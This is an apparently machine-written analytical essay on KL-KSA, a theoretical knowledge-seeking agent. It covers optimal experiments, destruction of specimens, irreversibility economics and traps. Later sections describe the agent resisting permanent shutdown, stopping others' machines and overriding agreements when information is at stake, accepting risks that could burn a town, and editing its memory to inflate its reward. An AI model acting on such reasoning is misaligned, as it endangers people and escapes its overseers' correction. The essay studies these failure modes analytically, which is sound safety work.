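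Uncertainty about the shape of the response can weaken the preference for harder pushes in another way. If the response is a straight line with an unknown slope, harder pushes teach more only because the range of possible responses widens in proportion to the push. A Gaussian process is a more flexible model that assumes only that similar settings give similar results. In its most common form, the agent is equally unsure about every setting far from those it has tried, so a push of 100 teaches no more than a push of 10 if both are that far away.

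An agent that uses a Gaussian process still tends to test the edges of the permitted range. *BITS for GAPS* (2025) describes a program that uses one to choose data for predicting the activity coefficient, a measure of how far a chemical mixture departs from ideal behavior. Over the first six rounds, the most uncertain points lay at the highest and lowest temperatures. A Gaussian process interpolates between data points, and a point at the edge has neighbors on only one side. As the program filled in the gaps over 30 rounds, the greatest remaining uncertainty fell. So an agent with a flexible model tests extremes because it has the least data there, and it has less reason to return once it has tested them.

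*Model-based Design for GPs*, a textbook chapter on such models, recommends spreading tests evenly over the range when the experimenter knows little about the response in advance. An agent following that advice would still test the extremes, but would not concentrate on them.

A stronger push can also make the result noisier. A heater at full power churns the water, which makes the thermometer reading fluctuate. Suppose the noise variance is $1+u^4/10{,}000$ for a push of size $u$. A push of 1 then yields 0.5 bits, a push of 10 yields 2.8 and a push of 100 yields 0.5 again. The best push is 10, so an agent that only maximizes information would go no further. If the push instead adds noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of its size, on top of the thermometer's own noise, more force never reduces the information, but the gains soon become small. A push of 100 yields 3.32 bits, and no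 push yields more than 3.33.

Whether KL-KSA would choose a violent test depends on what it could observe during the test. The damage may become serious before noise overwhelms the signal. Engineers can learn from crashing cars into walls at high speed, for example, because the instruments survive well enough to record how the car crumples.

### Finding a breaking point

The strongest possible intervention is useless for answering some questions. Suppose an agent has a supply of identical brackets that all break at the same unknown load. The agent can apply 100 levels of load, and the lowest level that breaks a bracket is equally likely to be any of them. The agent's uncertainty about that level is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits.

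Loading a bracket to level 100 teaches nothing, because every hypothesis predicts that it will break. Loading it to level 1 yields only 0.08 bits, because it will almost certainly hold. Loading it to level 50 is the most informative test and yields a full bit, because the bracket is equally likely to break or hold. The agent then keeps testing the middle of the remaining range, and finding the breaking point takes about seven tests and breaks between three and four brackets on average.

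The agent could spare most of these brackets by starting at level 1 and raising the load on a single bracket one level at a time, which would break one bracket but take about 50 tests. Both methods yield 6.64 bits in total, so the choice between them depends on how much the agent discounts later information. With one test per step and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, halving is worth about 6.5 bits and climbing about 4.4. With $\gamma=0.9$, halving is worth about 5.0 bits and climbing about 0.8.

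Intermediate methods do nearly as well as halving and break fewer brackets. With two brackets to spare, the agent can load the first to levels 14, 27, 39, 50 and so on, in steps that shrink by one each time. When it breaks, the agent takes the second bracket and climbs one level at a time through the gap. This takes at most 14 tests, compared with 99 for a single bracket. With three brackets the worst case is nine tests, and with five it is seven, the minimum. So nearly all of the time saved comes from being willing to break a second bracket. An agent that counted a broken bracket as even a slight loss would seldom break five. KL-KSA would do so to save a test or two, if it had plenty of brackets and no other use for them.

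No method can do much better than seven tests, because of a general ceiling on what one experiment can teach. The ceiling follows from a third way to write the expected information gain. Splitting the logarithm in $\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_o\nu(o)\log_2\frac{\nu(o)}{\xi(o)}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[IG]=H(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu\,H(\nu)$$

The first term, $H(\xi)$, is the entropy of the agent's forecast of the outcome. The second is the average entropy the outcome would still have if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) uses the same difference to measure how much a learner can learn about an unknown function from a set of readings.

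When an experiment has a countable list of possible outcomes, the second term cannot be negative, so the gain cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome. A test that ends in "broken" or "intact" yields at most 1 bit, however hard the agent hits the bracket. A blackout that reveals one of eight districts yields at most 3 bits. The heater example had no such limit because its formula assumed a thermometer with unlimited resolution. A gauge with only 16 possible readings yields at most 4 bits, even after a push that would yield 6.6 bits with unlimited resolution.

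Better instruments, rather than greater force, raise the limit on how much one experiment can teach. A testing machine that raises the load smoothly and records the level at which the bracket gives way has 100 possible results, so it settles the question with one bracket, possibly in a single step. An agent that could build such a machine would have no reason to use up three or four brackets. So some of the damage an ignorant experimenter does comes from crude observation, and a capable agent would avoid that part for its own reasons.

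### Ignorance and noise

The best load for the bracket was also the one whose result the agent could least predict. The entropy-seeking agent always chooses the action with the least predictable outcome. It maximizes $H(\xi)$ in the formula above and leaves out the second term.

The second term can safely be left out as long as it is the same for every experiment. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes how this shortcut, known as maximum entropy sampling, avoids a layer of difficult calculation. If the thermometer is equally noisy at every heater setting, the setting with the least predictable reading is also the most informative.

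The shortcut fails when some experiments are noisier than others. For example, three actions might each have two equally likely results, with two of the actions concerning the rattling pump.

| Action | Entropy of the outcome | Part due to noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the pump | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Listen to the pump | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

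An entropy-seeking agent rates all three equally. If it could toss ten coins at once, it would value them at 10 bits and choose them over the pump. In the heater example, the variance of the reading is $u^2\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where the first term comes from ignorance of the effect and the second from noise. Testing shrinks only the first term. KL-KSA therefore values testing the heater less as it learns, whereas an entropy-seeking agent continues to find a noisy heater rewarding after it knows the effect exactly.

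*Bayesian experimental design for the active nitridation of graphite by atomic nitrogen* (2011) includes a simulated experiment in which maximum entropy sampling can be compared with choosing by information gain. The experimenter had to learn two parameters by adjusting one control between −1 and 1. When the noise was the same at every setting, a first test at the boundary of the range reduced uncertainty most. When the size of the noise depended on the setting, maximum entropy sampling started in the middle, where the results were most uncertain. With either kind of noise, choosing by information gain gave accurate values for both parameters after two experiments.

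People make a mild version of this mistake. Psychologists have found that they often choose questions by how unpredictable the answer is, which works as well as maximizing information only when all sources are equally reliable.

Aslanides and colleagues tested the two rules on complete agents in 2017. They ran the agents in 10-by-10 grid mazes, usually for 200 steps, and averaged the results over 50 runs. At each step, an agent planned by sampling 600 possible futures. One entropy-seeking agent, called Square, received minus the probability of each observation as its reward. The other, Shannon, received minus the logarithm of that probability, so its expected reward for an action was the entropy of the outcome.

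In one of these tests, a noisy tile next to the starting position trapped the entropy-seeking agents. It produced random observations from a range so large that each was less probable than anything the agents could expect to observe elsewhere.

The other test had no special source of noise, only a dispenser that gave out points three quarters of the time. The outcome depended on what the agents knew in advance. In one version they knew the layout of the maze and had to learn only where the dispenser was. The fuller write-up of the experiments reports that KL-KSA then visited 77% of the reachable tiles on average and the entropy-seeking agents about 66%. This gap means little, because the standard deviations across runs were 20 to 30 points. Once KL-KSA found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it valued every action at zero and chose among them at random. Part of its lead came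 from this wandering. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because it was the one thing in the maze they still could not predict.

In the second version, the agents had to learn about every tile separately. KL-KSA visited 98.8% of the tiles, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, while Square visited 87% and Shannon 73%. Shannon did worse partly because the planning program needs to know the maximum possible reward to weigh its options properly. Shannon's reward is a logarithm with no upper limit, so an improbable enough observation can earn any amount. Information gain does have a limit, because an agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it has.

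These are small experiments from nearly a decade ago, with programs that planned only a few steps ahead. The noise was on a separate tile, and nothing an agent did in the maze was irreversible. The results support the claim that an agent rewarded for information does not seek disorder for its own sake, but they don't show how much damage it would do when damage is informative. The random wandering is relevant to that question, because an agent that values every action at zero has no reason to prefer a harmless one.

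More recent tests of the principle come from statistical work on choosing inputs for a model. *Bayesian Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models* simulated responses that each came from one of two linear rules, selected by a hidden variable. The program had to learn both rules and how often each applied. With ten-dimensional inputs, its error fell fastest when it chose inputs by information gain, estimated from samples of its true posterior beliefs. The error fell more slowly when it used a faster approximation of those beliefs. A program that estimates its uncertainty poorly can therefore choose worse experiments even when it has the right objective.

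An agent can ignore noise only if it recognizes it as noise, which affects how far the result for KL-KSA carries over to real machines. KL-KSA could recognize the noise in the maze at once, because none of its hypotheses allowed the noise to follow a pattern. An agent with more hypotheses would check first. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that a stream of random-looking bits follows one particular pattern, and the rest to pure chance. It expects to gain about 0.01 bits of information from its first look and at most 0.08 bits from any number of looks, so it leaves after a few. A weaker agent that could not tell chance from a pattern too complicated for it to learn might keep provoking the same violent, chaotic event, expecting to understand it next time.

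### Testing a plant that has to keep running

Engineers in refineries and chemical works have long had to balance how informative a test is against how much it disturbs the process. To control a process automatically, they need a model of how it responds. They build one by system identification, in which they vary an input such as heater power, record the response and fit a model to the record. Strong, varied signals give good models, but they also spoil product, wear out valves and alarm the operators. Engineers therefore use plant-friendly identification, which looks for the most informative signal within limits on how far and how abruptly the input moves, how far the output strays from its target and how long the test lasts.

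In the heater formula, information depends on the sum of the squared pushes, so a friendlier test with a signal a tenth the size must last a hundred times as long to yield the same information. If pushes of 10 yield 3.3 bits in an hour, pushes of 1 take about four days. A signal that switches between its upper and lower limits is always at full strength, whereas a sine wave with the same limits has half the average square and takes twice as long to yield as much information about the effect. Engineers who want a friendly test to finish soon therefore still keep the signal at its limits.

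Engineers accept the longer, gentler test to protect the product and the equipment, much as doctors cap doses in drug trials to protect patients. Their model also only has to be accurate near the conditions where they plan to run the plant. A gentle test is enough for that, while a harder one would produce data about conditions they intend to avoid.

An operator who wanted only the most productive setting could stop testing the bad ones after a while. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* points out that a learner looking for a function's highest value needs to identify only the region where the function is high, and can concentrate its samples there. An agent that wants to know the whole function has to sample the poor settings too.

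A plant's operating history makes this worse. Suppose it has a thousand readings at its usual setting, and that the prior and noise variances are both 1, as before. One more reading there yields about 0.0007 bits, while a first reading at an untried setting yields 0.5, some 700 times as much. If the responses at the two settings have a correlation of 0.9, the first reading at the new one still yields about 0.13 bits, more than 170 times as much. Physical models and reports of accidents elsewhere would reduce the difference further, possibly by a lot. But operators have usually left a setting untried because they thought it dangerous, so in a well-run plant the most informative tests tend to be the ones operators forbid.

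## Would it destroy what it studies?

A test that wrecks a plant also prevents any further tests on it, and KL-KSA weighs the loss of the information those tests would have yielded. Whether this is enough to protect an object depends on how much the agent could still learn from it intact, how soon, and how much it would learn by destroying it.

### Three looks and a dissection

Suppose an agent has a single beetle of an unknown species. The first three looks at it would yield 3, 2 and 1 bits, and later looks would yield nothing. Dissecting it would yield 6 bits about its internal organs that looking can't provide, but the agent couldn't look at the beetle again afterwards. A look and a dissection each take one step, and for now the agent has nothing else to study.

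At every step, the agent can dissect now, which is worth 6 bits, or look first and dissect at the next step. If the look yields $g$ bits, looking first is worth $g+6\gamma$, because the delay multiplies the value of the dissection by the discount factor. Looking is therefore better when

$$g+6\gamma>6,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad g>6\,(1-\gamma)$$

The right-hand side is what the agent loses by delaying the dissection one step. The agent needs to compare this loss only with the gain from the next look. Each look yields less than the one before, so if the next one does not justify the delay, no later one will.

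With $\gamma=0.9$, delaying the dissection by one step reduces its present value by 0.6 bits. Each of the three looks yields more than that, so the agent looks three times and then dissects. With $\gamma=0.4$, the reduction is 3.6 bits, which is more than any look yields, so the agent dissects at once. The table gives the present value, in bits, of every sensible plan.

| Plan | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.6$ | $\gamma=0.4$ |
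|---|---|---|---|
| Dissect at once | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Look once, then dissect | 8.40 | 6.60 | 5.40 |
| Look twice, then dissect | 9.66 | 6.36 | 4.76 |
| Look three times, then dissect | 9.98 | 5.86 | 4.34 |
| Look three times, never dissect | 5.61 | 4.56 | 3.96 |

The agent dissects the beetle at once if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, after one look if it is between 0.5 and about 0.67, after two if it is between 0.67 and 0.83, and after three above that. Greater patience delays the dissection but does not prevent it. Never dissecting the beetle is the worst plan in every column.

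*Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the effective horizon, a simpler measure than the one given earlier. It is 10 steps for $\gamma=0.9$. The agent keeps looking as long as the next look yields more than the dissection's 6 bits divided by this horizon, which is 0.6 bits for $\gamma=0.9$.

The discount factor may also reflect danger. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a constant discount is appropriate if the agent has a fixed probability of surviving each step. An otherwise patient agent with a 10% chance of being shut down at every step should act as if $\gamma$ were 0.9, and the sooner it expects to be shut down, the sooner it dissects. Danger to the beetle has the same effect. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 but the beetle has a 10% chance of rotting away at each step, the agent loses about 0.65 bits by waiting a step, instead of 0.06.

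An agent that compared only immediate gains would always dissect at once, because 6 is more than 3. With $\gamma=0.9$ it would give up about 4 of the 10 bits available. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming* (2016) argues that an optimal design must account for all relevant future effects of each decision. Huan and Jagalur (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, survey methods that do so and describe them as still emerging. Until machines can plan this way without heavy computation, real agents may destroy specimens earlier than KL-KSA would.

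The one-look rule can also recommend dissecting too early. Suppose a look at a pupa now would yield 0.5 bits, and a look at the adult that emerges at the next step would yield 5. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rule recommends dissecting at once, which yields 6 bits. Looking at the pupa, then at the adult, and then dissecting the adult yields a discounted total of about 9.9 bits.

Having other work makes the agent dissect sooner. If it could go on to other studies worth $w$ bits per step indefinitely, each look at the beetle would delay those studies as well as the dissection, so another look would be worth taking only if it yielded more than $6(1-\gamma)+\gamma w$ bits. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 2 bits per step from other work, the threshold is 2.4 bits, so the agent looks once, dissects and moves on, and can never take the other two looks. The agent would leave the beetle alone only if the other work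 yielded more than 6 bits per step, and then only until that work ran out.

### What would spare the beetle

If the agent had a thousand identical beetles, it would dissect one immediately, whatever its discount factor, because it could look at another afterwards. With $\gamma=0.9$, that plan is worth 11.05 bits instead of 9.98. The agent would then have nothing left to learn from the other 999, so it would gain nothing by dissecting a second one.

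Real beetles differ from one another. Suppose dissecting each one would reveal half a bit of information about internal peculiarities that looking can't reveal. Once an agent has dissected the first beetle and finished looking, it would dissect all the others in the box if no other experiment were more informative. It would stop early only if its hypotheses treated the peculiarities as chance, because observing them would then teach it nothing.

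When there is only one beetle, the agent has more reason to look before dissecting it, because no other beetle can supply the looks it would lose. How long this delays the dissection depends on how quickly the looks lose their value. If the first yields 3 bits and each later one half as much as the one before, the agent takes 3 looks with $\gamma=0.9$, 6 with 0.99 and 9 with 0.999, so a horizon ten times as long delays the dissection by only three more steps. If the looks lose value more slowly, yielding 3 bits, then 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 and so on, the agent takes 4, 49 and 499 looks for the same values of $\gamma$.

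The discount also affects when an agent dissects the beetle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives its knowledge-seeking agents a fixed final step. If such an agent did not discount, and learned at least a little from every look, it would keep looking and dissect the beetle at the final step. *Universal Intelligence* considers a discount that divides the gain at step $i$ by $i^2$, which makes an agent more patient as it ages. At the agent's first step, waiting one step would reduce the dissection's value by three quarters, so it would dissect the beetle at once. At its twentieth step, waiting one step would reduce the value by 9%, so it would take all three looks first.

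An object that keeps producing new information is much better protected. Suppose the agent studies a coral reef, each look yields 1 bit while the reef exists, and blasting it apart yields 6 bits. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, looking forever is worth 10 bits, so the agent leaves the reef intact. With $\gamma=0.8$, looking forever is worth only 5 bits, so the agent blasts it.

This protection has limits even for a patient agent. The agent must be learning how the reef works, not just seeing random change. KL-KSA would expect to learn nothing more from watching a box that only flickered at random, so it would open the box, whereas an entropy-seeking agent would leave it closed. And if the agent's total uncertainty at the start is finite, no object can yield 1 bit per look forever. An agent that started with 3,000 bits of uncertainty could expect fewer than 5,000 looks to yield more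 than 0.6 bits each, and after those the reef would lose its protection.

Whether the agent spares the reef also depends on what else it could do. If it had other work that yielded 0.5 bits per step indefinitely, each look at the reef would have to yield more than 1.05 bits for the agent to spare it. A look yields only 1 bit, so the agent would blast the reef and turn to the other work. A camera that watched the reef without taking up any of the agent's time would prevent this. The agent could do its other work and still receive the reef's 1 bit per step, well above the 0.55 bits needed to spare it.

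If the agent already had a scanner that could read the beetle's organs without damaging them, the beetle would survive. With $\gamma=0.9$, scanning first and then looking is worth 11.05 bits, the same as having a spare beetle and about 1 bit more than looking and then dissecting. The agent would therefore put at most roughly 1 bit's worth of effort into getting a scanner.

A future scanner does less to prevent destruction. Once the agent has finished looking at the beetle, waiting ten steps for the scanner would reduce the value of the 6 bits to about 2.1, so the agent dissects the beetle now. The beetle would survive the scan, but the agent could learn nothing more from it, and survival alone adds nothing to the agent's objective. A future scanner can save an object that yields 0.5 bits at every look, which is slightly too little to protect it otherwise. If the scanner will be ready within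 16 steps, the agent keeps looking until then, scans the object and leaves it whole.

A future instrument might also extract more information than dissection can today. If it would yield 12 bits instead of 6 from a beetle with no looks left, the agent would wait up to 6 steps for it with $\gamma=0.9$ and up to 68 with $\gamma=0.99$. But if the new instrument also destroyed the beetle, waiting would only delay its destruction.

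Finally, suppose dissection reveals only the same 6 bits that the three looks would supply between them. The agent still dissects the beetle at any discount factor below 1, because it gets all 6 bits in one step, while the looks are worth only 5.61 with $\gamma=0.9$. It would spare the beetle only if looking were as fast, with the next look alone showing everything that dissection would. It would then choose to look because that leaves the later looks available.

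### What economists found about irreversible choices

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s, mostly in decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development with uncertain consequences. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later should require a larger expected benefit before taking an irreversible step now. The value of the information gained by delaying such a step is called quasi-option value.

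The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Keeping the forest for two periods is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. Suppose the odds are even. An owner who had to make a final decision now would clear the forest if doing so were worth more than 190, the average value of keeping it. If the owner could wait a period, learn whether the forest is valuable, and clear it only if it is not, waiting would be worth 230 on average, so clearing it today would have to be worth more than that.

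Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains the higher bar. The immediate gain from clearing must exceed the present value of the expected loss in cases where the owner would later want to undo it. In the example, that loss is 180 with probability one half, or 90. Clearing may still meet that bar. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which must then be balanced against its costs in the usual way.

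People seem to reason like this to some extent. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people take less irreversible positions at first when they expect more information before their later choices.

KL-KSA needs no such correction, because its value function already accounts for the observations it would lose through dissection. The economists' case for waiting assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the irreversible act reveals the answer, as only dissection reveals the beetle's organs. Dependent learning, they say, strengthens the case for some development.

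Fisher and Hanemann consider independent learning the more relevant case for many decisions about nature. Drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but researchers can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing it. An agent studying the plants would have the same reason to leave the forest standing, but that reason wouldn't apply to an agent studying how the land behaves after clearing.

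They also ask how much development it takes to get the information. If any amount of development reveals everything, it may be best to develop only a little. If removing one of the beetle's legs yielded all 6 bits, the agent would remove the leg and keep observing the rest of the beetle. Learning from small samples could therefore do more than patience to protect objects from KL-KSA.

Economists and KL-KSA also value information for different reasons. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. This condition is natural for the forest's owner, who gains nothing from learning that the forest was precious once it has been cut down. But KL-KSA values a bit of information just as much when it can no longer act on it.

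The OECD's chapter also reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002). The study found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. KL-KSA's objective doesn't include those ordinary values. If the study is typical, the agent therefore keeps only the weaker of the two reasons for preserving a forest, though according to the chapter there is little evidence either way.

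For a living species, that reason could still be strong. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) describes a wild perennial grass, related to corn, that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico slated for development. A hybrid might have saved American farmers about $4 billion a year in replanting costs. KL-KSA would get no reward from the savings, but it could gain information from the plant's genes. It could get most of that information from a few plants, so it would have reason to protect the population while cutting up some of the plants.

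Some damage heals, and Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, treat irreversible damage as the extreme case of slow recovery. A polluted lake may take years to clear after the pollution stops, and its trout may never return if another species has taken their place. If the beetle could recover from dissection, the agent with $\gamma=0.9$ would dissect it first, provided it could look again by the second step after the dissection. If recovery took longer, the agent would look once or twice before dissecting, and if it could not look again until the ninth step or later, it would take all three looks first. An agent that wrongly expected a lake to recover quickly would pollute it too early and lose the trout.

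### How scientists use up irreplaceable specimens

Archaeologists often face the problem in the beetle example when they study old bones. Extracting ancient DNA or measuring isotopes destroys part of an irreplaceable bone. Pálsdóttir, Bläuer and colleagues (2019), in *Not a limitless resource*, report that destructive sampling of animal remains has grown much faster than the effort to collect and curate them. They propose guidelines for this sampling because earlier ethical debate dealt with human remains.

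For *Histotaphonomic analysis of bone bioerosion reveals a regional framework of diverse deathways*, researchers examined microscopic decay in Neolithic human bones from southeastern Italy. This required pieces at least a centimeter square, cut through the full thickness of the bone's dense outer layer. The researchers recorded the remains fully before cutting and took most of their samples from pieces that earlier studies had already removed. For *The genomic history of the indigenous people of the Canary Islands*, the researchers sampled only what they strictly needed and used teeth and small bones.

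A patient KL-KSA would adopt most of these habits because they increase the information it gains. Recording a bone before cutting it corresponds to taking the looks first, and using a piece that somebody has already cut off loses no further looks. Looking first can also make the cut more informative. *A Beginner’s Guide for Using Bone in Marine Mammal Research* warns that sampling archaeological bones without understanding their context can seriously compromise the interpretation of the data. Suppose a look yields no information by itself but raises the value of cutting the bone from 6 bits to 7. With $\gamma=0.9$, looking first is worth $0.9 \times 7 = 6.3$ bits, so the agent looks before cutting.

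KL-KSA might be more careful than human researchers in one respect. A team that drills into a rare bone gets the result, but much of the loss falls on researchers who would have studied the bone later. KL-KSA expects to do the later studies itself, so it weighs the discounted value of the studies it would lose against the value of drilling now.

The researchers who worked on the Italian and Canary Islands remains got permission from the authorities responsible for them. The marine mammal guide calls it unethical to take samples without considering agreements with descendant communities. *Ethics of DNA Research on Human Remains* begins its guidelines by requiring researchers to follow all local regulations, and some of its authors had seen researchers fail to keep their agreements. KL-KSA would keep such an agreement only if breaking it would lose more information than the bone could supply,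 for example by closing other collections to it.

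## Does the objective contain any limit of its own?

KL-KSA spares a beetle or keeps an agreement only to avoid losing information. It has the same reason to protect its own ability to learn. If a test blew up the laboratory with the agent inside, the agent would lose everything it might have learned later, so the objective itself gives it a reason to avoid some disasters.

### Traps

Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to traps, meaning states that the agent cannot leave and in which it can learn nothing more. The agent also behaved as they expected in several toy experiments.

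Suppose the building with the rattling pump also has a vault whose door locks permanently behind anyone who enters. An agent inside would still not know whether the pump has a cracked valve or a worn bearing, but both hypotheses predict that it will see blank walls with probability 1, whatever it does. The information gain is therefore zero at every step, and every policy the agent could follow in the vault has a value of 0. Listening to the pump is worth 0.53 bits, so the agent stays outside.

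The gain inside the vault is zero whenever the hypotheses agree about what the agent will see there, even if the walls are not blank. A detuned television would show a constantly changing picture, but both hypotheses would give the same odds for every pattern, so the gain would still be zero. In the 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau told Muehlhauser that his earlier, entropy-seeking agent might stare at such a screen forever. That agent would walk into this vault and have no reason to leave, so the protection against traps depends on the strict measure of information.

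Many disasters are not traps in this sense. A burning city, for example, is not a trap if the agent can get out and go on learning. Many traps are also not disasters, such as a comfortable room in which nothing ever changes.

Death is usually a trap. Orseau explained that the agent can foresee it if its body, including its sensors and limbs, counts as part of the environment. The agent can then predict that a falling anvil would destroy its body and that it would receive no more information. The same reasoning applies to being switched off permanently, so KL-KSA also has a reason to prevent that.

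### Why the agent cannot fake knowledge

Muehlhauser had asked about wireheading, a term that recalls experiments in which scientists let rats directly stimulate their own reward circuitry. Ring and Orseau had shown that some advanced agents working for reward would likewise take control of their own inputs. Such an agent values a 100-point signal the same however it was produced.

Information gain is different because, as Orseau put it, the agent already knows what it would introduce. Suppose it tapes a photograph of a cracked valve over its own camera. It knows it will see a cracked valve whichever part of the pump has failed, so both hypotheses give that observation a probability of 1 and the gain is 0. If it taped up one of a hundred photographs at random, the gain would still be 0, because both hypotheses give each photograph a probability of 1/100. Orseau thought knowledge seeking might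 be the only non-trivial goal an agent cannot fake in this way, though he said he was not completely sure.

This rules out some of the disasters that people imagine, because an agent gains no information from staging a catastrophe whose outcome it controls. The blackout was worth 3 bits because the agent did not know which of the eight districts would be the last to get power back. If it had reconnected the districts in an order it chose, it would have learned nothing from seeing which came last.

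Because KL-KSA cannot fake information gain, it also has to keep getting its observations from the things it studies, such as the real pump and the real grid. By contrast, a reward-seeking agent that had taken control of its own reward signal might leave the rest of the world alone, except where it saw a threat to that signal.

Orseau's argument assumes that the agent remembers everything. KL-KSA's history is complete by definition, but a real machine stores its history in memory that something could erase. Suppose a machine is 99% sure that the valve is cracked, erases the evidence so that its weights return to 0.5 and 0.5, and then learns the same thing again. If information gain is defined as the fall in entropy, the erasure loses 0.92 bits. Relearning regains them at least one step later, when they are discounted slightly more, so the machine has no reason to erase the evidence.

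If the gain is instead defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old, the erasure would itself count as a gain of about 2.3 bits, and the machine could repeat the cycle indefinitely. The two definitions have the same average only when beliefs change by Bayes' rule, which forgetting does not follow. A programmer who chose the divergence would need to prevent the machine from editing its own memory.

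### Gaining information and having little uncertainty

It would be careless to describe KL-KSA as minimizing its uncertainty, because an agent with that goal could be dangerous in a way that KL-KSA is not, depending on what the uncertainty is about.

KL-KSA gives no value to entering a trap where its observations would be the same whatever it did. In the vault, its weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5 because Bayes' rule multiplies each by 1 at every step, so it would never find out what was wrong with the pump. The vault would be ideal for an agent that wanted to be certain about its next observation. Orseau mentions to Muehlhauser that an agent that understood its goal as learning to predict all possible futures could jump into such a trap, because its predictions would then be perfect.

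An agent that wanted predictable observations could also destroy things. Suppose a workshop has ten machines, and each has an independent 50% chance of starting every morning. The morning's observation of which machines start has an entropy of 10 bits. This agent would scrap the machines, because that reduces the entropy to 0.

KL-KSA would gain nothing by scrapping the machines. If it already knows the odds, it has nothing to learn from the machines, whether or not it scraps them. If it does not know the odds, scrapping the machines loses information. According to Aslanides and colleagues, KL-KSA's reward comes from the uncertainty in its model. That model covers how the world would respond to every action the agent might take, and removing the machines does not resolve the uncertainty about them.

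The agent might still silence parts of the world for a while. Suppose listening to the pump gives the right answer 90% of the time because the machines next to it are loud, and would give it 99% of the time in silence. Listening in silence yields about 0.92 bits instead of 0.53, so the agent would stop the machines for one round of listening if it lost less than about 0.39 bits by doing so, regardless of what they were making or for whom.

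### The price of ending all learning

Orseau's claim that the agent gives no value to entering a trap holds when the agent learns nothing by entering. If the pump's repair record hung inside the vault, the agent could read it before it had only blank walls left to observe, so entering would be worth 1 bit. Whether the agent enters would then depend on how much it could learn by staying outside.

Let $g$ be the average number of bits that an experiment yields, and $q$ the probability that it ends all learning. Let $V$ be the value of everything else the agent could go on to learn. If the agent skips the experiment, it has $V$. If it runs the experiment, it has $g$ plus $V$ multiplied by its chance of surviving. It therefore runs the experiment when

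$$g+(1-q)V>V,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad g>qV$$

With $g=5$ and $V=100$, the agent accepts any risk below 5%. At a risk of 4%, running the experiment is worth $5+96=101$ bits, one more than skipping it.

Two refinements each lower this figure a little. If the catastrophe also destroyed the result, the agent would get the 5 bits only when it survived, and the limit would be $5/105$, or about 4.8%. If the experiment takes one step that the agent could have spent on other work, the agent compares $V$ with $g+\gamma(1-q)V$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and other work that yields 1 bit per step indefinitely, $V$ is again 100, and the limit is about 4.0%.

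An agent that accepts such a risk once will accept it again. Suppose it can choose at every step between safe work worth 1 bit and an experiment worth 5 bits that carries a 4% risk of destroying it. With $\gamma=0.99$, doing the safe work forever is worth 100 bits, and running the dangerous experiment every time is worth about 100.8. KL-KSA therefore runs the dangerous experiment every time. On average it destroys itself by the 25th experiment, and it has less than a 2% chance of surviving a hundred.

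The agent's patience matters here, as it did with the beetle. If the safe work still yields 1 bit per step, an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ has 10 bits to lose and accepts a risk of up to 44% for the same 5 bits, while an agent with $\gamma=0.999$ has 1,000 bits to lose and accepts a risk of at most 0.4%.

These figures are all for catastrophes that end the agent's learning. Suppose instead that the experiment has a 4% chance of burning down a nearby town but would leave the agent and its instruments untouched. If the agent still had studies planned in the town worth 10 bits, it would lose $0.04\times10=0.4$ bits on average from the fire. If it had finished with the town, it would lose nothing, and the condition would become $g>0$, even if the town were certain to burn. The agent would still choose a more informative experiment over this one, but it would have no preference between this one and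 a safe experiment that yielded the same 5 bits.

$V$ also tends to fall as the agent learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a finite amount of information to gain. $V$ cannot exceed the entropy of the agent's current weights. A surprising observation may raise that entropy for a while, but on average it falls, and the agent accepts greater risks. If the agent could gain only 10 more bits after an experiment that yields 5 bits, it will accept a 50% risk of destruction to run the experiment. If it could gain fewer than 5 more, it will accept certain destruction.

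The agent postpones dangerous experiments but doesn't give them up. Suppose it has 100 steps of safe work at 1 bit each, after which nothing safe is left to learn, and one experiment that yields 5 bits with a 20% risk of ending everything. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the expected discounted total is about 55.2 bits if the agent runs the experiment first and about 63.4 if it never runs it. Running it last gives about 65.2, because by then there is no safe information left to lose. A KL-KSA that has learned almost everything would therefore be less careful than one that has just started.

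### Traps that the agent does not foresee

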